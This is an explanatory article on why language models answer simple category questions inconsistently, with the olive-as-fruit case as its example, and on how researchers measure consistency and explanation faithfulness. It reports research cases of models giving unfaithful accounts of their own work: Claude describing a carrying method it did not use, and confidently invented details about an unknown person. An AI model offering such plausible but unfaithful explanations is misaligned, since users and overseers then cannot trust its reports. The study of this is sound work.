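# Consistency and invented justifications in language model answers to simple categorisation questions

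## What a category question asks and how a language model answers it

A category question asks whether an item belongs to a category, as in "Is an olive a fruit?", or which category it belongs to. Fruit, like vehicle or furniture, is a superordinate category, meaning a broad everyday category that contains narrower ones. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer such a question one way in one conversation and the opposite way in the next, with a confident reason each time. Researchers disagree about the cause. The categories may be unclear, the models may lack stable concepts, or training and the procedure for choosing words may distort what the models have learned. Researchers also disagree about whether the reasons have anything to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

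Some category questions get different answers from different people, and others don't. Botanists say an olive is a fruit because it is a drupe, a fleshy fruit with a single stone, like a cherry or a peach. A botanist would also say it is not a vegetable. A cook who puts salted olives in a salad might well call the olive a vegetable, and might say it is not a fruit. Both would say it is not a vehicle.

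Suppose a user asks a model whether an olive is a fruit. The model replies, "Yes. An olive develops from a flower and has a seed inside, which makes it a fruit." The user opens a new conversation, which contains no text from the old one, and asks again in the same words. This time the model replies, "No. People cure olives in salt and eat them in savoury dishes, so an olive belongs with the vegetables." Both replies cite true facts, and neither expresses doubt.

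### Ambiguity and vagueness

The two replies may not contradict each other, because "fruit" is ambiguous between a botanical sense and a culinary one. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to choose between the same two senses for the tomato in a tariff case, *Nix v. Hedden*. In the judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Horace Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But he saw no evidence that traders gave the word a special meaning, so he applied the ordinary meaning for the purposes of the tariff. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* quotes his statement that all of these are vegetables in common language.

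Choosing a sense of a word does not always settle a category question, because a single sense can be vague, meaning that its boundary is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives "child" as a word that is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean someone's offspring at any age or an immature offspring, and the second meaning has no sharp upper limit. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which sense was intended, but this will not settle whether a particular teenager is still a child.

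"Fruit" works in much the same way. An olive is clearly a fruit in the botanical sense, but it is hard to classify in the culinary sense because cooks have no exact rule about how sweet something must be, or how often it must appear in desserts, to count. The olive is therefore plausibly a borderline case of the culinary category, meaning that competent speakers disagree about whether it belongs, with each other or with their own earlier answers. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) gives the elevator as a borderline vehicle, so "vehicle" is vague too. But an olive is clearly not a vehicle, so neither ambiguity nor vagueness would excuse a model for answering that it is one.

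Égré treats vagueness as a special form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are close together. The precise readings of "tall", such as taller than 185 cm and taller than 186 cm, differ only slightly, whereas the two meanings of "bat" (the animal and the sports equipment) are unrelated. The two senses of "fruit" fall in between. They share many of their most familiar members, such as apples and peaches, so a listener can easily miss a switch between senses and hear a contradiction.

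A reply could avoid this trouble by naming both senses. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. They observe that the model presents the result in confident prose, and that users often treat it as the answer when they might have treated a person's view as one input among others. Their examples are contested terms such as "hate speech" and "qualified". The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often the collapse occurs. The "yes" and the "no" about the olive both fit the description, though the stakes are much lower.

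### From the question to the answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of computation, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software then chooses one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again.

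*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates the loop with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In this example, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. If the software picks "all", the network computes new probabilities for the word after it, and "the" then has a probability of 0.77. Each step depends on the user's text and on what the model has already written.

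This loop works the same way for any text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it produces answers because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. Developers then strengthen this tendency in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses marked with the one that people or another model preferred, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

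A language model learns about categories largely from the same prediction task. In one of the textbook's examples, the model has to predict the word "flowers" in a sentence about being surrounded by roses, dahlias and peonies. A model that learns to predict such words also learns that all three are kinds of flower. The training text presumably contains mixed evidence about olives. Botany pages put "olive" close to "fruit" and "drupe", while recipes put it close to "capers" and "anchovies".

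Suppose that after "Is an olive a fruit?" the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other openings such as "Botanically". If the software draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, two separate conversations will begin with opposite answers 36 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.3). The network and its probabilities are the same in both conversations, so the difference comes only from the random draw. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of the less probable tokens.

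The reason that follows comes out of the same loop. Once "Yes" is part of the text, the network computes the next probabilities with "Yes" in view, and words about seeds and flowers become likely. After "No", words about salt and salads do. In symbols:

P(answer and reason | question) = P(answer | question) × P(reason | question, answer)

A model can give two answers nearly equal probability even when the words of the reason are easy to predict after either one. A fluent, assured explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model strongly favoured the answer it explains. Many recent models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The answer then depends on the reasoning text, but the model still generates both one token at a time.

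A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare words further ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. They found the rhyme word "rabbit" already active in the network before the model began the line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Answering a category question is a very different task, and rhyming creates an unusual need to look ahead. But it remains possible that some of the material for a reason is already present when the model writes "Yes".

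Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", whether the user requests it together with the answer or afterwards. If the model has no access to information about the computation behind its answer, the explanation cannot reflect that computation. The argument depends on whether models have such access, which is an empirical question, and Sarkar's position paper reports no experiment on it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, adopt the argument but conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. An explanation could also be right without any introspection. The same network produces the answer and the reason, so an association between olives and seeds could make both "Yes" and a later mention of seeds more probable.

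### Correct, consistent, plausible, faithful

A reply like the ones above can be judged on correctness, consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. The first two concern the answer itself. An answer is consistent if it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question and to questions that logically constrain it. A model that accepts that all drupes are fruits and that olives are drupes, but denies that olives are fruits, is inconsistent even if it never changes any of the three answers. The other two concern the stated reasons, which are the explanation the model writes for its answer. Plausibility is how convincing those reasons sound to a reader, and faithfulness is the degree to which they reflect what actually determined the answer.

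With a little care, the olive can be made to fail each of these tests while passing the other three.

A model's answers can be consistent, and its reason for them plausible and faithful, even when every answer is wrong. For example, a user might ask whether an olive is a fruit in the botanical sense, and the model might wrongly answer no every time, on the ground that olives are savoury. Many readers would find that reason convincing. It would also be faithful if savouriness really determined the answer, so that the model would have answered yes about something similar but sweet. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an explanation can faithfully reflect how a model reached an incorrect answer.

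It is harder for a model to be inconsistent without also failing in another way. If a question has one right answer, a model that answers both "yes" and "no" is wrong at least once. But "Is an olive a fruit?" doesn't specify whether "fruit" is meant in the botanical or the culinary sense. A model might answer yes in one conversation because it relied on the botanical sense and no in another because it relied on the culinary sense, and give that sense as its reason each time. Both answers are defensible and both reasons are convincing and faithful, but the answers are inconsistent.

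A model might always answer yes to the botanical question and add that it does so because the words "olive" and "fruit" often occur together. That could be exactly what happened in the network, but the explanation would not be plausible, because hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for classifying an olive as a fruit.

Suppose the same model gives the same answers but writes a different reason, that an olive is a fruit because it develops from the ovary of a flower and encloses a seed. A botanist would give the same reason. But we are assuming that the pairing of the two words produced the answer and that the facts about the ovary and seed had no influence on it, so the reason's only fault is that it is unfaithful.

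Plausibility is the easiest of the four to judge from a single reply, which is part of the problem. A reader needs some botany to check correctness, further replies to check consistency, and evidence about the model's workings to check faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), an early paper on the tension between the two, warns that developers' efforts to make explanations more appealing to users might make them less faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite more recent studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect. They also point out that plausibility depends on the reader. A doctor may spot the flaw in a medical explanation that impresses a patient.

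### Two kinds of invented justification

A model's justification is invented if it states something false or if it played no part in producing the answer. "An olive is a vegetable because olives grow underground" is invented in the first sense, since olives grow on trees. The ovary explanation in the last example is invented in the second sense, because it is true but the model did not use it to reach the answer. Neither kind implies an intention to deceive.

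Anthropic's researchers documented a case in arithmetic where Claude explained its answer with a valid method that it had not used. They asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. When they traced the computation, they found that Claude had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined its last digit. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing them.

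A model's explanation for calling an olive a fruit could also differ from how it reached that answer, because it can reproduce a textbook definition of fruit whatever produced its "yes". Such a mismatch is easier to detect in arithmetic, because the school method has definite steps that researchers can look for inside the network, while judging category membership has no agreed procedure to compare with. Anthropic cautions that even for short prompts, its method for examining the model captures only a fraction of the total computation.

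False facts can also arise in another way. In the same work, the researchers found that Claude declines by default to answer questions, for lack of information, and that internal features for familiar names switch this default off. The default can switch off even when the model has learned nothing about a person except the name, and the model then produces plausible but untrue details. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, Claude stated quite reliably that an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays chess. These questions were about people, but for categories, the mechanism seems more likely to matter with an obscure plant whose name the model has seen a few times than with the olive, which many texts describe.

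The two kinds of invention also don't always occur together. If a network associated olives with root crops, and that association produced the answer "vegetable", then "olives grow underground" would be false but faithful. A botany book can show that the claim is false, but not whether the model's answer depended on it or on the true sentence about the ovary.

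## How inconsistency is measured

The easiest consistency test for a model to pass repeats one question word for word. Harder tests change the wording, negate the question, or compare answers to different questions that constrain each other. In any of these tests, two answers can also differ because the second question means something slightly different, the item is a borderline case, or the scoring software misread a reply.

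### Repeating the question

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an olive is a fruit in ten separate conversations, and the model answers "yes" seven times and "no" three times. One common score, pairwise agreement, is the share of all possible pairs of runs that have the same answer. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 join two "yes" answers and 3 join two "no" answers, so the score is

(21 + 3) / 45 = 0.53

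More generally, if answer k comes up n_k times in n runs,

pairwise agreement = Σ n_k (n_k − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this formula for a different task, scoring how often a model turns the same written requirement into equivalent logical formulas. According to the paper, the scoring formula matches the per-item term in Fleiss's method for measuring agreement among several raters.

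Entropy measures how hard the next answer is to predict. If p_k is the share of runs that gave answer k, entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. When 70% of runs give one answer and 30% give another, entropy is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits.

| "Yes" | "No" | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
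| 3 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The table is symmetrical because neither formula depends on which answer is right. If every "yes" and "no" were swapped, the 21 and the 3 would still add up to 24, and the two terms of the entropy would only change places. If the question is about the botanical sense, "yes" is correct, so a model with seven "yes" answers is right more than twice as often as a model with three. Their scores are still identical, and a model that wrongly answers "no" all ten times gets a perfect consistency score.

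An even split still gives an agreement of 0.44, so 0.53 is near the bottom of the scale. With only ten runs, a model that gave each answer half the time would still produce a split of seven to three, or a more lopsided one, in about a third of experiments. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) is stricter and counts a model as "sure" of a multiple-choice question only if at least nine of ten answers are identical. It reports the share of questions the model was sure of separately from the share of those it got right.

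Current models differ a lot on this test. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times each. It scored the repeated answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77 on the two questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98. The exact figures don't carry over to category questions, because guessing a particular person's opinion is a different task from classifying an olive.

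The score also depends on temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49 will look almost perfectly consistent. Repeating a question also can't show whether mixed answers come from a fault in the model or from a borderline case. People change their minds about borderline cases too, so a seven-to-three split on the olive might be no worse than a person's answers.

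Stated reasons seem to vary more than short answers. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about a research paper eight times and compared the texts of all 28 pairs of runs. The average similarity was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, and 0.55 for questions that required a justification. But two justifications can make the same point in different words, and longer answers have more room to vary.

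### Rewording, translating and reordering

Researchers can reword a question to test whether a model's answer depends on the exact words. Some answers will differ even when the wording is identical, so researchers first need to measure how often the model agrees with itself on the same question. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, measured this baseline for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They then had the model paraphrase or translate each question, because they reasoned that it should treat its own paraphrase as equivalent to the original. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the model's answers agreed 88.9 per cent of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 61.5 per cent of the time between the original and the paraphrase. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its English and German answers agreed 51.2 per cent of the time.

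A difference in accuracy between languages limits how high such scores can go. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly in English and 60 per cent in German, it must get at least 20 per cent right in English but wrong in German, so its answers can agree on at most 80 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored well below these limits. A model can also be consistent but wrong. Ohmer and her colleagues give the example of a model that names Marrakesh in both languages when the right answer is Rabat.

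The study's simplest questions had one right answer in any language, but category questions do not always have one. German uses "Obst" for fruit as food, while "Frucht" also covers the botanical sense. A model that says an olive is a fruit in English but is not "Obst" in German may be right both times. A paraphrase within English can also shift the meaning. "Would you call an olive a fruit?" leans more towards the culinary sense than "Is an olive a fruit?" does.

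More recent work finds the same kind of sensitivity, though there is some dispute about its size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their answers to five paraphrases of each. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions for about 70 to 85 per cent of the questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which covers seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates, attributes much of the reported sensitivity to how answers are scored. A program that looks for an exact string misses correct answers that are phrased differently, and some prompt wordings elicit such answers more often. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates.

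These findings are compatible because the second study measured changes in a model's overall performance, and a model can score 80 per cent under two wordings while changing its answer to many individual questions. But the second study shows that researchers should check the scoring before they attribute inconsistency to the model.

*JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for models that grade other models' output. In its tests, a Claude Sonnet model seemed to judge relevance differently under two wordings of the instructions. However, the software could not read the format of 33 per cent of the model's replies under one wording, against 12 per cent under the other, so the researchers did not treat the difference as sensitivity to wording.

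Dropping replies that can't be read as yes or no also removes some meaningful answers. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about medical images, excluded between 3.2 and 8.7 per cent of replies, many of them hedges such as "possibly" or "cannot determine". If a model is asked whether an olive is a fruit and gives both senses of the word, a yes/no scorer will either discard the reply or wrongly record it as a yes or a no.

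*PSF-Med* reports the flip rate, which is the share of questions where at least one paraphrase changes the answer. This rate tends to rise with the number of paraphrases, since each one is another chance for the answer to change. Comparing all pairs of paraphrases avoids this problem, and on a sample of 500 questions it ranked the models in the same order as the flip rate did.

Reordering the options is a cleaner test, because "fruit or vegetable?" and "vegetable or fruit?" plainly mean the same thing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people across alternative forms of the questionnaires, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Reversed comparison questions, which swap the two things being compared,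 use the same idea.

### Negating the question

A model that answers "yes" to "Is an olive a fruit?" should reject the claim that an olive is not a fruit. A model that says "yes" to everything would be consistent when asked the same question repeatedly but would fail this test, so negation is a useful check for a bias towards agreement.

Negative questions are awkward in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound as if the speaker expects a "yes". The answer can also be unclear, since a "yes" to "Is an olive not a fruit?" could mean that an olive is a fruit or that it isn't. The benchmark avoids these problems by pairing "Is it true that" with "Is it false that", and the same pairing would work for questions about categories.

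Models have trouble with negation even when the wording is clear. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), researchers added a negation to prompts about facts, logical puzzles and images, then checked whether each model changed its answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of cases. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer did change, the new one nearly always belonged to the same category as the old one. The models could apparently identify the kind of answer required, but they often repeated the one that the negation ruled out.

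A model that contradicts itself about whether an olive is "not a fruit" may be mishandling the word "not" rather than misunderstanding what a fruit is. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models with downloadable weights, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found components that processed negation correctly even though the models often gave wrong answers. Attention modules in later layers promoted simple shortcuts, and accuracy improved greatly when the researchers switched those modules off.

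### Linked questions across a hierarchy

If every A is a B, and x is an A, then x is a B. For example, every drupe is a fruit and an olive is a drupe, so an olive is a fruit. It also follows that x has every property that all Bs have, so if every fruit develops from a flower, an olive does too.

Early tests of such links examined models' internal representations instead of asking the models questions. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto in 2021 trained a classifier on the representations of models such as BERT, an early language model from Google. They used it to predict whether one word named a subcategory of another, then rebuilt a hierarchy from the predictions. This and similar studies suggested that BERT had learned to some extent that the relation carries over from one level to the next.

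Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, tested answers directly. They extracted a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 119 clusters of yes/no questions from it:

- 96 clusters concerned a single link. Some used four wordings of a true link, such as "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?". Others reversed the link ("Is every medical specialist a surgeon?") or joined unrelated jobs ("Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist?").
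- 12 clusters followed a path of several links, for example from orthopaedic paediatric surgeon up to medical specialist.
- 11 clusters tested whether a narrower concept inherits a property, such as having surgery as its field.

All the questions in a cluster should get the same answer. The researchers called a cluster inconsistent if the answers were mixed, and incomplete if all of them were wrong, since the model might lack the fact. Nine open models, all from 2023 or earlier, gave mixed answers on 9 per cent (Mistral 7B) to 41 per cent (Flan-T5 XL) of the clusters. Inheritance of properties was hardest. Every model failed at least 4 of the 11 clusters, and one failed 6. Incomplete clusters were rare, so the models usually had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

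One answer that differs from the rest makes a whole cluster inconsistent, so a model can answer quite accurately and still get a moderate inconsistency score. For example, a model that independently got 5 per cent of questions wrong would give mixed answers on about 19 per cent of four-question clusters.

Some of the failures also look reasonable. When Uceda-Sosa and colleagues asked whether an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon is an infection control physician, one model replied that such a surgeon might work in infection control, but not as their main field. The researchers accepted that this was technically correct, but marked it inconsistent because the model had answered similar questions with a plain "no". Their inheritance test raises a similar problem, because "orthopaedic paediatric surgery" describes that surgeon's field more precisely than "surgery".

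Stating the missing facts in the prompt reduced the rate of inconsistent clusters to between 5 and 14 per cent. In a second, smaller hierarchy about home loans, doing the same made several models slightly less consistent.

A stricter score, hierarchical consistency, requires the model to answer a question correctly and then answer it correctly again with each broader category substituted. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses it alongside plain accuracy. The score mixes consistency with correctness, because a model that gets every version of the question wrong fails in the same way as one that gives contradictory answers.

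Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, tested whether a model that answers questions about a topic's background facts correctly also answers a harder question about that topic correctly. This is a looser link than a logical one. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. For every question, they found pairs of its concepts that ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, connects directly, and turned those facts into yes/no questions, such as whether books are used for school. Some smaller models answered "yes" to almost everything, so the researchers matched each true fact with a false one.

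The background score for a question is the average of the model's accuracy on the true facts and its accuracy on the false ones. Sahu and colleagues used this score to predict whether the model would get the main question right. Conceptual consistency is how well the score predicts this, measured as average precision, which is high if the model correctly answered most of the questions with the best background scores. The researchers tested ten models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Conceptual consistency was low overall and generally rose with size, although the two largest models, with 30 and 66 billion parameters, did equally well.

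That rise may be partly an artefact of the metric. Even a random predictor's average precision roughly equals the share of questions the model gets right, so a more accurate model tends to score higher whether or not its background knowledge explains its answers. The study is also only partly about category questions, since "is a" was one of the 14 relations it covered.

### Asking a model to judge its own examples

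A model asked for a fruit might answer "olive" and later deny that an olive is a fruit. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, noticed the same pattern in arithmetic. ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then said that "7+8=15" was false.

The researchers first considered asking a model for an answer and then asking it whether that answer was correct. But a model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score, so they asked for a right or a wrong answer at random and checked whether the model's later verdict matched the request. In other tasks, they made the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Its score ranged from 52 per cent on a task about conflicting instructions to 95 per cent on trivia.

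Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, applied the method to ten everyday categories that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied in 1975. They measured the correlation between the probability that a model completes "An example of a fruit is a" with a given word and the probability that it accepts that word as a correct answer. The correlation was only about 0.32 for the open model Gemma-2-9b.

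Word frequency, rather than inconsistency, explains part of this gap. A model may accept that an olive is a fruit but seldom name one, because "olive" is a rarer word than "apple" and competes with every other fruit. When Rodriguez and colleagues corrected for how probable each word is without the question, the correlation rose to 0.50. Typicality may explain some of the remaining gap, since a typical fruit is a natural example even after allowing for how common its name is. The researchers also had to choose a cutoff for each category, which they admit was somewhat subjective. Their method treats every item as either in or out, which is a poor fit for borderline cases.

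*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a broader set of tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, the model wrote something to a specification and then judged whether it met that specification. Two tests used altered multiple-choice questions, four used answers with good, bad or incomplete reasons, and six used examples and properties of a concept. For instance, a model might write an unusual example of a concept and then say whether the text is a valid example. The tests used 491 concepts from existing benchmarks and yielded 3,951 pairs of outputs and judgements in total.

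Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, they corrected each score for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over the models, agreement was 0.89 for a single valid example, 0.77 for a list of properties and 0.60 for a list of examples. With chance at one half, a score of 0.60 corresponds to 80 per cent agreement, so the models rejected about one in five of their own lists. A list is a harder test than a single example because one doubtful item can lead the model to reject the whole list. The lowest score was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for recognising an explanation that the model had deliberately left incomplete.

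In one failure, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example of a concept and listed several of its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then answered that the example did not have all of them. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each to see how much of the disagreement was random. On average, 92 per cent of a test's runs matched its most common result, so most failures were repeatable.

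The design has a weakness that Li and colleagues had tried to remove. After the model writes a valid example, the second prompt asks whether it is valid, and after the model writes an invalid one, the prompt asks whether it is invalid. The consistent answer is "yes" either way, so a model that agrees with everything would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Their concepts include technical ones such as Bayes' rule, so the scores may not hold for fruit or furniture, though the tests would work for those categories with few changes. A related measure, the potemkin rate, measures how often models that define a concept correctly then misapply it.

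### Consistent choices and good choices

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher self-consistency repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's score on a medical exam benchmark. The pattern did not hold within individual models, which were no more likely to make mistakes about the concepts on which they were most consistent. Because the study covered only ten models, this is weak evidence that consistency does any harm. The association also weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test on incomplete explanations. The findings are still a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

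Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, separated the two properties using a game where the quality of each choice can be calculated. The model is given a secret pair of objects, say a grapefruit and a faucet, and must help another player find it among 100 pairs. It can send only one of six descriptions, such as "about the size of a football". It could pick the description that fits the pair best, or the one that best distinguishes the pair from the others.

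Huynh presented each item with the options in two different orders and checked whether the model made the same choice. Raw agreement would be misleading, because a model that picked one option 93 per cent of the time, whatever the objects, would make the same choice in both orders about 87 per cent of the time. Huynh therefore subtracted the agreement that each model's general preference for certain options would produce.

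The experiment used seven small open models and three methods of reading a choice from a model's probabilities, giving 21 combinations. In all 21, the choices depended on the objects. But in 8, the model's success at singling out the pair was statistically indistinguishable from that of random choice, and in 5 the chosen descriptions fitted the objects worse than random ones would. The correlation between responding reliably to the objects and doing better than random was only 0.30. Different methods picked the same option only about 60 per cent of the time.

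These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main result comes from 125 items about size, so it is weak evidence of how the best current models would play. The game is also not a category question, though the same gap could appear with categories. A consistency score would not reveal that a model always judged botanical fruit by sweetness, because finding that error requires a standard from outside the model. For the culinary sense of "fruit", the obvious standard is what people say, but people don't always agree.

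## The view that the categories themselves are unclear

If people disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, nobody should expect a model that learned from their writing to settle the matter. On this view, much of the inconsistency comes from the language rather than the model. Evidence for this dates from the 1970s, when psychologists began to measure disagreement about everyday categories.

### Typical members and borderline cases

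People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. Eleanor Rosch studied this difference, called typicality, by asking people to rate items. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) then asked people to list the attributes of such items and found that the most typical members shared the most attributes with the rest of the category. Oranges, like most fruits, are sweet and eaten raw, while olives are neither. In their ranking of 20 fruits, reproduced by the publisher Macmillan, the orange comes first and the olive last, just below the tomato. The elevator, Égré's example of a borderline vehicle, comes last among the vehicles.

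A penguin is an atypical bird but clearly a bird, so low typicality does not by itself make membership doubtful. *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* raises this objection to early studies, whose data may show only that typicality comes in degrees. Experiments in which people had to name an object or answer yes or no are better evidence about whether membership itself is unclear.

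The linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers and asked what they were. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) recounts that people named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed about the ones in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. They also tended to call the same object a "bowl" when it had food in it, according to *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a set of course notes from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle.

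In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again in a second session. One question was whether an olive is a fruit, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items that another 24 students rated as moderately typical, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that overall, 17 per cent of answers went against the majority, and students changed 12 per cent of their own answers after a month.

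Those averages include many easy items. *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) reports a similar test of 60 students with eight categories, including fruits and vegetables. The students repeated 90 per cent of their answers after three to four weeks, but only about 82 per cent for items in the middle of the typicality scale. On those items, up to about 35 per cent of answers went against the majority.

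At that level of disagreement, two people picked at random would give the same answer only about 55 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A model that says "yes" to the olive in seven of ten conversations has a pairwise agreement of 0.53, so it is about as consistent as two different people and much less consistent than one person asked twice. Which comparison is fairer is debatable. The model learned from the writing of many people and has no memory of the earlier conversation, so asking it again is a little like asking someone new. But a user who treats the model as a single adviser could reasonably expect it to be as consistent as a single person.

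### Why people change their answers

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with an item's typicality along a fairly regular curve. In his account, people compare an item with their idea of a typical member and answer "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. Both the idea and the threshold can shift between occasions. Small shifts don't change the answer for a chair, which is far above the threshold for furniture, or a cucumber, which is far below it, but they can for bookends, which are close to it. Some items don't fit the curve, including animals such as whales and bats, whose appearance is a poor guide to their biology.

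People may also switch to a different standard. Someone who thinks of sport as competition will count chess and may leave out hiking, while someone who thinks of it as physical effort will do the reverse. Verheyen and colleagues tested whether the same person switches between such standards. They had 60 Belgian students classify 132 items twice, a month apart, in three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and three improvised ones, such as things to rescue from a burning house. In the ordinary categories, the students changed about 16 per cent of their answers.

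The researchers then used a statistical model to sort each set of answers into one of two groups, based on which items the student tended to accept. A student who landed in different groups in the two sessions had probably used different standards. This happened to 73 per cent of the students in at least one of the six categories. For fish, one standard may resemble a zoologist's and the other a seafood cook's, as with the two senses of "fruit". The researchers had chosen the categories because they were known to divide people in this way, so they expect the figure to be lower for categories in general.

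If a lack of context caused most of the changes, telling people the purpose of the classification should make their answers more stable. Hampton and colleagues tested this by giving two groups of students different purposes and a third group none. For fruits and vegetables, one group read that the classification was for trade and another that it was for a mail-order catalogue. Across all eight categories, 18.6 per cent of answers went against the majority in the group given no purpose, compared with 17.1 and 18.0 per cent in the other two. The difference was not statistically significant. Students given a purpose were also no more consistent on the retest. The main exception was a department store scenario for tools and furniture, where students seem to have pictured the layout of the shop.

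A borderline case can stay borderline even when people know why they are classifying it. Asking about the botanical sense of "fruit" may make the answer clearer than mentioning trade does, because botany defines the term, while mentioning trade only explains the purpose of the classification.

### The olive that is "a fruit or a vegetable"

In a 1988 experiment, Hampton asked 40 students to rate items from −3 (clearly not a member) to +3 (a very typical member), with 0 for undecided. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (Aerts, 2007) reports the results as membership weights, calculated by dividing the number of positive ratings by the number of nonzero ratings. The olive had a weight of 0.5 as a fruit, 0.1 as a vegetable and 0.8 as a member of "fruits or vegetables".

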